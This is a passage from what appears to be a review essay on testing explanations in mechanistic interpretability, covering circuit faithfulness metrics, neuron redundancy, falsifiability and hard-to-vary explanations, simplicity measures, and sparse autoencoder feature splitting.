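Mahale (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Mahale asked what would happen if two competent auditors examined the same model with the same software but made different reasonable choices, such as what to put in place of a removed connection or how to score a circuit. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small with Chen and colleagues' name task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the criteria set in advance.

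The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the work happens and how widely it is spread. For 73.2 per cent of pairs, the statements differed. The most common statement was that the work happens mainly in the early layers, and the next most common was that it happens in the late layers. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only on where the work happens, the statements still differed for 27.1 per cent of pairs.

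Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they got the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but circuits with unrelated errors would agree almost as often. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale presents this as a direct answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

The two studies differ in ways that could account for much of the conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and chose settings that kept the circuits accurate. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits range from 10 connections to 10,000, and a third of them have only 10. Circuits of the least accurate size were right 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing if the choice is between two names. Circuits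 that guess will agree only by chance, but they don't count as rival explanations because they fail to explain the model's behaviour.

Poor circuits can't fully explain the low agreement, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at the sizes where circuits were about 95 per cent accurate. But the two studies also measured different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly tested whether a circuit was as accurate on other words as on its own. They do report that pairs of circuits agreed about which examples they got right in 78 to 93 per cent of cases, but unrelated errors would produce similar figures. Their circuits were roughly 88 to 96 per cent accurate, and two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79 per cent of examples if both were 88 per cent accurate, and on 92 per cent if both were 96 per cent accurate. Both findings could therefore be true, because the circuits may succeed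 equally often and still fail on different examples.

The settings that Mahale varied also change what a circuit has to explain. If researchers set the removed connections to zero, the circuit has to produce the behavior by itself. If they fill those connections with activations from a similar prompt, the circuit can rely on whatever the two prompts have in common. Mahale's auditors therefore disagree partly because they are explaining different things. A regulator who received both reports wouldn't learn this from them unless the auditors had stated exactly what their circuits were meant to explain.

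### Scar, Simba and twelve neurons

Similar questions arise about groups of neurons. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers gave up on single neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In one example, the model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons makes it answer "Simba", but removing 18 random neurons from the same layers doesn't.

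Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. The study reproduced the same kind of effect in three smaller models, though it didn't test Cammarata's 18 neurons or the estimate of 90 per cent. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from an easier question, which asked only who the main character is. The model switched to the intermediate answer (here, Simba) in 28 of 32 cases across all questions of this type. Overwriting random neurons never had this effect.

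A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tried them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, and seven and eight in the other two. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

Those subsets are not rival explanations, because the neurons' effects mostly add up, and any few with a large enough combined effect can change the model's answer. This also fits Yavuz's observation that separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred its original answer, but in only 4 of 13 where its preference was stronger. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.) Shone and Dunlap (2026) similarly report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, but that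 most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

Larger models may have even more of this redundancy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or part of a word to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, though these neurons are a smaller share of its total.

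Yavuz also found a case where two conflicting explanations passed the same tests. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Someone who tried this on a question about France might conclude that the selected neurons store the fact that its capital is Paris. Another explanation is that they supply something the model needs for any question in this format. The two explanations imply different results if the neurons are given the values they have on a question about another country. When Yavuz did this, the model's preference hardly changed, which is strong evidence against the first explanation.

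## What makes an account of a network testable?

Yavuz could choose between two explanations of the capital-city neurons because they predicted different results for the same experiment. Karl Popper thought that the possibility of failing such a test separates science from everything else. In 1935 he argued that observations can show that a theory is false but never prove it true, so a scientific theory has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He objected to the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler because nothing could happen that would make their supporters give them up.

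A falsifiable theory can still be a poor one, and much depends on whether the evidence came before or after the explanation. Someone who already has the data can adjust an explanation until it fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with general relativity, which predicted how far the sun would bend passing starlight before Arthur Eddington measured it during the 1919 eclipse, so Einstein could not have fitted the theory to that measurement. They also distinguish between more data of the same kind, which the researcher happened not to have, and data that exists only because someone looked for a place where the explanation might fail, as Eddington did. An explanation gains more support from passing a test of the second kind.

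An explanation of a network can be tested by using it to predict the network's mistakes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced a task in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives something, and described a circuit that finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice. If this is correct, repeating the right name should confuse the model. The researchers took texts in which John gives Mary something and added a sentence that mentioned Mary again. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these texts without knowing the circuit.

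### From "handles syntax" to a prediction

If a model writes worse sentences without a certain attention head, Hu and colleagues would say this shows that the head matters, not that it "handles syntax". They give the example of zebra finches, whose singing suffers at once when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region, but recovers when the same region is permanently damaged. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions downstream, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. In a neural network, removing a component can instead understate its role, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss.

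The claim becomes testable once it names an operation, for example that the head carries the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position just before the verb. For a prompt that begins "The keys to the cabinet", it then makes four predictions:

- Replacing the head's output at that position with its output for "The key to the cabinet" should change "are" to "is".
- Replacing it with the output for another plural subject should change nothing.
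- Neither replacement should affect the tense.
- Replacing the head's output at other positions should leave the verb alone.

Three of the four concern what stays the same. They are needed because crude damage to the head could also change the verb.

*Interpretability in the Wild* includes a test of this kind. It proposes that some early heads detect a repeated name and pass on where it first occurred, not the name itself. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with ones that carried a different position, the model's preference for the right name fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they disrupted the heads that receive the signal. Replacing the outputs with ones from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same position caused less than 8 per cent of that fall. If the heads passed on the name itself, the second replacement should also have caused a large fall.

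Naming the operation is one of six principles that Hu and colleagues propose. Each marks a point at which researchers tend to conclude more than they have shown:

| Principle | What the researcher should ask |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Would another way of measuring give a different picture? |
| Object | Is the neuron, direction or circuit the right thing to study, given the levels above and below? |
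| Use | Does the network use this information or only contain it? |
| Role | What operation does the part perform? |
| Organisation | How do the parts depend on one another? |
| Invariance | What stays the same across conditions and training runs? |

For organisation, they cite an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to its previous course. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each half can therefore restore the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown. The principles are useful for designing experiments like this, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough.

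### Three tests for a circuit

A claim about a circuit usually has three parts: its components are enough to produce the behaviour, nothing outside the circuit does the same job, and each component contributes. *Interpretability in the Wild* has a test for each part. Let F be the average difference between a model's logits for the right name and the wrong one, where logits are the scores from which the model calculates probabilities. F(M) is the value for the full model, and F(C) is the value when researchers knock out everything outside the circuit C. The symbol ∖ means "without".

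- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.
- Minimality: for every component v there should be some set K of other components for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example that shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Two neurons, A and B, both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The circuit with only A reproduces every output, as does the circuit with only B and the circuit with both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B tie and each leaves out half of the mechanism. A completeness test detects the omission. If we remove A from both the A-only circuit and the full model, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still works through B. A direct intervention detects it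 too, because setting B to 1 when the input is 0 makes the model output 1, while an account that mentions only A predicts 0. The circuit with both neurons also passes the minimality test, since A becomes essential once B is removed.

GPT-2 has this sort of redundancy. Removing the heads that copy the right name to the output reduced the model's preference for that name by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. The full circuit's preference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, reproducing 87 per cent of it. A cruder circuit without the backups came within 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it was the better explanation.

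The full circuit has too many subsets for anyone to check completeness directly. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a computer search for the worst subsets found a difference of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's whole preference. Strictly, the circuit failed, though it would have passed on the earlier tests alone. On minimality, every component made a difference of at least 1 per cent, which is not a demanding standard.

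Later papers use "faithful" and "complete" for other tests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the performance with every component knocked out and 1 is the full model's performance. It calls a circuit complete if removing it does as much damage as removing everything. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls a similar measure "kill", and notes that faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit can support but not how much the model depends on it. Describing a circuit as "faithful and complete" therefore doesn't tell readers which tests it passed.

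Scores above the full model's are also easy to misread. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a circuit of 79 heads that kept about 60 per cent of the model's margin in favour of the right label. An enlarged circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model. By the original formula, it fails on faithfulness because it no longer does what the model does. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) adds that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness even when both are the same size and come from the same search method.

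### Scrambling what shouldn't matter

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, focuses on an explanation's claims about what is irrelevant. The researcher replaces each internal value with its value on another input that is equivalent under the explanation. If the explanation is right, all these replacements should preserve the network's behaviour.

In the toy network, suppose we claim that a₃ and a₄ together carry only whether the faces match. Then a smile and a frown are equivalent to a frown and a smile, so replacing both values with those from the second pair should not change the answer, and it doesn't. Suppose instead we claim that a₃ alone carries this information. When the input is a diamond, a square, a smile and a frown, a₃ is 1. When the faces are reversed, a₃ is 0, and copying that 0 into the first run changes the correct "yes" to "no", which refutes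 the claim.

The method can't catch an explanation that includes too much. An explanation in which every detail of the network matters leaves the researcher nothing to scramble, so it passes automatically. The method also takes a lot of computation because it follows each path from input to output separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

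### Putting published circuits on trial

The words "small" and "large" in the three formulas let researchers judge a circuit generously. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with statistical tests. To pass the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. To pass the independence test, the performance of what remains after removing the circuit should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of cutting one of the added connections. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if cutting it has no more effect than cutting an added one.

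They tried the tests on six circuits. Two came from networks that a compiler had built from a known program, so the right answer was available:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (small model) | fail | pass | pass |
| Next variable name in Python documentation (small model) | fail | fail | pass |
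| Juana and Kristi's task (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Completing a date range with a later year (GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |

Around half the connections in the date circuit and a fifth of those in the name circuit turned out to be dispensable.

The passes deserve some suspicion, because a circuit passes each of these tests unless the data count against it. With too little data, almost any circuit would pass. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit. In two further tests, a circuit passes only if the data show that it beats random circuits. The GPT-2 circuits did well on these, and were more faithful than random circuits nine-tenths the size of the whole model. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise found that each of their 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size. This rules out luck,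 but it doesn't compare the circuits with serious rivals, since hardly anyone would propose a random set of connections as an explanation.

### How much the score depends on the test

To knock out a component, researchers replace its value with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a different prompt. Miller and colleagues looked at seven earlier works and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the name circuit, which had originally scored 87 per cent when whole components were replaced with averages. Cutting individual connections at the word positions the circuit specifies gave a median well above 100 per cent, though this procedure best matches the original claim. Using values from other prompts lowered the scores, and some combinations of methods could push them below zero. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave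 a much higher result than calculating one percentage from the averages. On a few prompts the score reached tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can average 87 per cent and still often behave nothing like the model.

The cause is clearest in a compiled network that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections matters only because it carries the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input preserves the positions, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the value to zero breaks the network. Earlier researchers had judged three search methods against a "correct" circuit based on setting values to zero, though the methods used values from other inputs, and none had fully matched it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both, all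 three methods found the correct circuit exactly.

So the choice of replacement is part of the claim, which is why Mahale's auditors were partly explaining different things. The name circuit has to include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all if the replacements are zeros, but only what determines which name if they are averages over similar sentences. Saying that a circuit "does the task" without specifying the replacement is therefore as vague as saying that a head "handles syntax".

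### Explanations that are hard to vary

David Deutsch thinks that a good explanation must be hard to vary, not just falsifiable. In the Greek myth of the seasons, the world turns cold each year because Demeter is sad that her daughter Persephone has to visit Hades. The myth is falsifiable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and in fact Australia has winter while Athens has summer. But it was a bad explanation even before anyone checked, because we could replace any of the gods with another and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the earth's axis is a hard-to-vary explanation of the seasons because every detail contributes to the result.

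Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the data it was fitted to, and k(E) is the complexity of E. E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum, meaning no small edit (inserting, deleting, replacing or transposing a few symbols) achieves a higher value.

This does rule out parts that make no difference, such as b₃ and b₄ in an account of the toy network's sixteen answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suspect that explanations from sparse autoencoders are easy to vary, because some dictionary entries hardly affect what the model does and can take almost any value.

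Deutsch's own example is harder for the formula to handle. Replacing Demeter with another goddess leaves the accuracy unchanged and the complexity roughly the same. If a tie still counts as a maximum, this edit doesn't count against the myth. If an explanation has to score higher than all its neighbours, the axial-tilt explanation fails too, since we can replace a word in it with a synonym of the same length. To tell these cases apart, we would already have to know which edits change the meaning.

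The result also depends on the language the account is written in. Suppose an account contains the number 199, the true value is 200, and the account becomes more accurate as its number gets closer to 200. In decimal notation, no single edit brings it closer, because getting to 200 means changing three digits, so the account looks hard to vary if we consider only single edits. In tally marks, adding one stroke gives the right number, so the same account is easy to vary as long as the better fit outweighs the extra stroke. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how many edits count as "small", but that doesn't remove the problem.

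A more serious limitation is that Acc covers only the old data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that altering a good explanation should make it worse at predicting new results, but their formula gives a better score to shorter descriptions of existing results. The account without b₃ and b₄ therefore scores better than the true one until someone tests a half-smile.

Under a test from Samuel Schindler, an added hypothesis is ad hoc if it accounts for the awkward data but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge gives any reason to believe it. "The head handles syntax, except in questions" would be ad hoc unless something about the head led us to expect it to fail on questions. This test seems closer to what Deutsch wanted than counting symbols, though it requires judging which reasons qualify.

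### Predicting what the network will do next

Geiger and colleagues say new cases matter so much because we see only a small sample of what a system does, most tasks have no clear boundary, and we often want to know how a network will behave after further training. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we say the child is using the three-step algorithm. If the child can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, the state we took to represent "same" represented at most "same expression".

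A network passes only if a pair of arrows sets the same internal variable that a pair of faces did. A contrived alignment map gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues therefore expect good predictions only when the algorithm's variables correspond to parts that are "native" to how the system works. They don't give an independent test of what is native, so a researcher could end up using the word for whatever happened to generalise. Making the prediction before running the new inputs avoids this.

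Their argument about further training is less developed. Predicting its effects requires knowing how the network learns, and matching an algorithm to a finished network doesn't show that. They cite suggestive evidence that networks begin to generalise when algorithms replace memorised answers, but no case in which anyone used an algorithm found in a network to predict the effects of later training.

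There is better evidence for new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after they altered a task in ways that shouldn't matter. In the name task, they used distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to locate the variable that records the order of the names. They then copied its value from an altered prompt into runs on ordinary prompts that Llama gets right. If those runs gave the answers the algorithm implies, the researchers predicted that Llama would also get the altered prompt right. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

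They compared it with two methods that need no theory of the task: trusting the model's own confidence, and training a probe on the last word of the prompt to recognise correct answers. The scores give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions:

| Altered task | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
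|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, with names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? Lira instead of dollars | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice exam with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction in a longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first on eight of the ten altered tasks. The price task best shows why fit and prediction differ. On ordinary prompts in dollars, the probe scored 0.955 and the simulation 0.907, so anyone judging by fit would have chosen the probe. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627 and the simulation's only to 0.856. The simulation's advantage was smaller on tasks whose mechanism researchers understand less well, such as the exam, whose questions range from law to algebra. On the exam's ordinary questions, the model's confidence was a slightly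 better guide than the simulation.

Huang and colleagues also found that variables with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this no longer held as IIA approached 100 per cent. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted poorly, perhaps because Llama computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Prediction can therefore distinguish between explanations that score equally on swap tests. It might also expose parasite features, though Huang and colleagues did not test any. Their method predicts only whether an answer will be right, but a full account of the mechanism should also let us predict which wrong answer the model will give.

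### Testing the tests

When a measure approves an explanation of a language model, there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore used ten systems with explanations that experts accept, including a gas that follows the gas laws, a population of predators and prey, logic circuits, a compiled transformer and a simulated 1970s microprocessor. They introduced known errors into each explanation and checked whether each of more than thirty measures detected them.

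Measures of how well an explanation reproduces a system's outputs, or of whether its variables are recoverable, did not reliably separate good explanations from broken ones. Some measures based on interventions did better. In six experiments with subtle faults, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) caught two, and only causal abstraction error caught all six. Causal abstraction error sets several of the explanation's variables at once, puts the matching parts of the system into corresponding states and compares the results. It also disturbs the parts that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing. Versions without that last step missed two of the faults. The same team designed the faults and causal abstraction error, so the measure still needs to be tested on faults chosen by others.

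About 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the broken explanations, but rare errors take more to detect. In one series of compiled transformers, the false explanation was wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect this grew in proportion to the length of the list. By the same reasoning, an explanation that fails on one input in a thousand will usually pass a few hundred random tests. Causal abstraction error is also measured with the alignment map taken as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

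## What does it mean for one account to be simpler than another?

Most people would reject a contrived map because it is complicated, and would choose the simpler of two accounts that pass the same tests. Doing this consistently requires a way to measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three, and on each of them a lower score is better:

- Number of entities: Pars(E) = the number of things that an explanation E posits
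- Description length: DL(E) = |E|_B, the number of bits it takes to write E for a reader who already has the background knowledge B
- Shortest program: K(E) = min{|p| : U(p) = E}, the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a computer U print E

A bit answers one yes-or-no question, so eight bits can pick out one of 256 possibilities. Suppose three accounts predict a network's behaviour equally well. The first posits one component that stores 2,000 numbers with no pattern. The second posits 100 components, each with one patternless weight. The third posits 1,000 components whose weights follow a rule: the nth weight is the remainder when n² is divided by 256. If we write every number in eight bits, the scores are as follows:

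| Account | Entities | Description length | Shortest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component, 2,000 patternless numbers | 1 | 16,000 bits | about 16,000 bits |
| 100 components, patternless weights | 100 | 800 bits | about 800 bits |
| 1,000 components, weights that follow the rule | 1,000 | 8,000 bits | at most about 300 bits |

Each measure ranks a different account as simplest. The first account also shows why Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the number of entities "slippery", because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and an enormous component counts the same as a tiny one. Description length avoids that problem but depends on the code. A code that could express the rule would make the third account much shorter. The shortest program exploits any computable pattern, but no general method can find it, so in practice we know only that it is no longer than the shortest one anyone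 has written.

### Green, grue and the choice of axes

All three measures have a deeper problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for any emerald that nobody examines before 2100.

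Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that it is more complicated than "green". If we start with "green" and "blue", a grue thing is green if someone examines it before 2100 and blue otherwise. Suppose some people instead grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where a bleen thing is blue if someone examines it before 2100 and green otherwise. They have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before 2100, and bleen otherwise".

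The toy network's first hidden layer has the same symmetry, because each vocabulary makes its own quantities look simple. In terms of neurons, the face comparison combines two quantities, as u = (a₃ + a₄)/√2. In terms of the rotated axes u and v, where v = (a₃ − a₄)/√2, the face comparison is a single quantity, but the neuron activation a₃ = (u + v)/√2 combines two. Unlike "green" and "grue", these two descriptions agree about every input. A closer parallel to "grue" would be the claim that a network compares the faces in every prompt tested so far but ignores them in all others.

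We can use simplicity to rank accounts once we have a vocabulary, but we can't use it to choose the vocabulary without already favouring one. Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a good record in past predictions. This favours a property like "singular", which linguists have used successfully for centuries, over a direction newly found by a computer. It is little help in choosing between two new directions.

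David Lewis showed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that any theory can be stated in a few words if any vocabulary is allowed. We can define a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, and then state the whole theory as "everything is F". Similarly, someone could define a new word to mean "computes what GPT-2 computes" and explain GPT-2 in one word. Lewis concluded that some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. We should compare the simplicity of theories only after stating them in natural terms.

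Geiger and colleagues mention naturalness as one way to exclude contrived alignment maps, but they point out that it would have to rest on something other than the ability to control the network, since contrived maps provide that too. The obvious base vocabulary for a network is the arithmetic its engineers built. A contrived map is then very unnatural, because its definition is an enormous table. But a₃ also becomes more natural than a₃ + a₄, and in the trained equality network, rotated directions matched the algorithm while groups of neurons did not. Defining everything in terms of this arithmetic therefore excludes the worst vocabularies but doesn't identify the best one.

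Program length seems to offer a way out. A theorem from the 1960s, called the invariance theorem, states that for any two general-purpose programming languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every explanation E,

K_U(E) ≤ K_V(E) + c

The constant is the length of a program in U that can run anything written in V. It doesn't depend on E, so the choice of language hardly matters for very long explanations. But if c covers translation in both directions, the two languages are guaranteed by the theorem to rank two explanations the same way only when the explanations' lengths differ by more than 2c. "Green" and "grue" differ by a line of code, well within that margin.

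The constant c can be arbitrarily large. We can take an ordinary language and change it so that the program "0" prints our favourite explanation, while every other program works as before but with a "1" added to the front. Our favourite explanation is now one bit long. The theorem still holds, with c about as large as the explanation's length in the original language. Most people would rightly say that this language is rigged, but they would need a reason other than program length to justify that objection.

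### A small dictionary and a large one

Which of two sparse autoencoders is simpler can depend on which entities we count. Suppose autoencoders A and B reconstruct a layer's activations equally well. A has a dictionary of 1,000 entries and uses 10 of them for each input, while B has a dictionary of 100,000 entries and uses 5. B is simpler if we count the entries used for each input, but A is simpler if we count all the entries in the dictionary.

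To compare description lengths, we first calculate how many bits are needed to identify the active entries. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 entries from 1,000, and taking the base-2 logarithm gives about 78 bits. There are about 8.3 × 10²² ways to choose 5 from 100,000, which gives about 76 bits. B has half as many active entries, but each comes from a list a hundred times as long, so its greater sparsity saves only about 2 bits.

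Each active entry also has a coefficient, which states how strongly it is present. At 8 bits per coefficient, B does save something. The dictionary itself has to be written down too, but only once. If the layer has 1,000 neurons and each number takes 8 bits, every entry costs 8,000 bits:

| Cost in bits | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the active entries, per input | 78 | 76 |
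| Coefficients, per input | 80 | 40 |
| Total per input | 158 | 116 |
| Writing down the dictionary, once | 8 million | 800 million |

Which dictionary is simpler depends on how much we want to explain with it. B starts with 792 million more bits than A but saves about 42 bits per input, so its total is smaller only after about 19 million inputs. B is therefore simpler for an account of a whole language model over billions of words. For an account of one behaviour on a thousand prompts, A is simpler, because it takes about 8 million bits and B takes about 800 million.

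The answer also depends on the code. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses a convenient upper limit on the number of bits per input, L₀(b + log₂D), where L₀ is the number of active entries, b the bits per coefficient and D the size of the dictionary. This code names the active entries one at a time, so it also records their order, which doesn't matter. The names then take about 100 bits for A and 83 for B, and B becomes the shorter account overall after about 14 million inputs instead of 19 million.

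### Descriptions as messages

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a way to communicate a network's activations. A sender transmits the active dictionary entries for each input, and a receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activations. The best SAE is the one with the shortest message among those that rebuild the activations accurately enough. Researchers more often aim for the fewest active entries, but Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that this fails in the extreme case, because a dictionary with one entry for every possible input needs only one active entry at a time.

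They illustrate this with GPT-2. An existing SAE with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active, needs about 1,405 bits for each word or part of a word. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376 bits. They give 13,993 bits for a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 words or word-parts, but this appears to be a slip. Their formula adds the bits for the coefficient to the bits for the name, whereas the published figure comes from multiplying them. Adding gives about 2,006 bits. The SAE still needs the fewest bits, but its lead over this dictionary is much smaller, and it is allowed some error, capturing only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations. But none of these figures includes the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, and that number would be astronomical for the one with an entry per text.

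They also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same error. Narrow dictionaries with many active entries learned dots and small fragments. Very wide ones with few active entries learned whole digits, close to copies of the training images. The shortest descriptions came from dictionaries in between, whose entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but the dictionaries described images, not a network's internals, and the researchers judged by eye that strokes were the most meaningful parts.

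### When one concept becomes several

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a general entry often breaks up into specialised ones, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an entry for punctuation marks that turns into separate entries for question marks, full stops and commas. Each of these is easy to understand, but the dictionary no longer contains "punctuation mark", which may be the concept the model uses. The paper also cites a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the entries in the larger one stood for new concepts, and the rest were narrower versions of old ones.

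Some splitting happens because it makes dictionaries sparser. Suppose that 10 per cent of texts are in French and 10 per cent are about food. One dictionary has an entry for each property. A second has three entries: "French but not food", "food but not French" and "both". They reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second never needs two entries at once, so it always has fewer active on average. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare such dictionaries by description length instead, with a cost for each entry of

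H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is how often the entry is active. The result depends on how often the two properties occur together:

| Share of texts that are both French and about food | Two entries: average active, bits | Three entries: average active, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (the properties are unrelated) | 0.20, 0.938 | 0.19, 0.954 |
| 8 per cent (they usually go together) | 0.20, 0.938 | 0.12, 0.685 |

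If we go by sparsity, we split the concepts whether or not they usually go together, but if we go by description length, we split them only when they do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that switching from sparsity to description length solved the problem of undesired splitting. That seems too strong, because whether an entry should be split depends on the texts as well as the network. "French food" will deserve its own entry if a researcher tests the model on French cookbooks, but may not if they test it on newspapers. One dictionary also gives a shorter description only because Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the description length of each entry separately. If we used one code for the whole combination of active entries, both dictionaries would give exactly the same description length, since we can always work out either one's active entries from the other's. They have a good reason to treat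 entries separately, because people can understand an entry only if its meaning doesn't depend on what else is active. But the choice between the dictionaries then depends on this requirement, and not on brevity alone.

Later work suggests that poor training is not the only cause of splitting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes data for which a random 1,000-entry dictionary scores better than the best possible two-entry dictionary, when the score combines reconstruction error with a penalty for activity. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that the best dictionaries reliably separate two features only if switching one off leaves the other free to take any of its usual values. "Animal" and "bird" fail this condition, because nothing can be a bird without being an animal.

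Nested concepts also lead to absorption, in which a general entry stops responding to some cases it should cover. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of an entry for female names. If another entry specialises in "Lily", the pressure for sparsity tends to turn the first into "female names except Lily". In one set of dictionaries covered by the review, average absorption rates reached about 35 per cent and rose with size and sparsity. Researchers measured these rates by comparing the entries with directions they had found using labelled examples, so the rates would be misleading if the model's own concepts differ from the labels.

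*HiPACE* (2026) works out when it is cheaper to represent a family of concepts only by what they share. Suppose a text mentions k fruits. Using one entry for "fruit" instead of k separate entries saves k − 1 active entries, each with a penalty of λ, but loses what is distinctive about each fruit, which costs α² per fruit. The single entry is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three fruits, the threshold is 1.5α². The researcher sets λ before training, so whether the dictionary includes bananas can depend on that choice about sparsity.

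Ayonrinde and colleagues suggested a different remedy, arranging the entries in a tree. The sender first states whether the text is about an animal and, only if so, whether the animal is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than separate entries for "bird" and "other animal", but someone who minimizes the number of active entries will never choose it, because a bird activates two entries in the tree instead of one. *Tree SAE* uses a hierarchical design of this kind.

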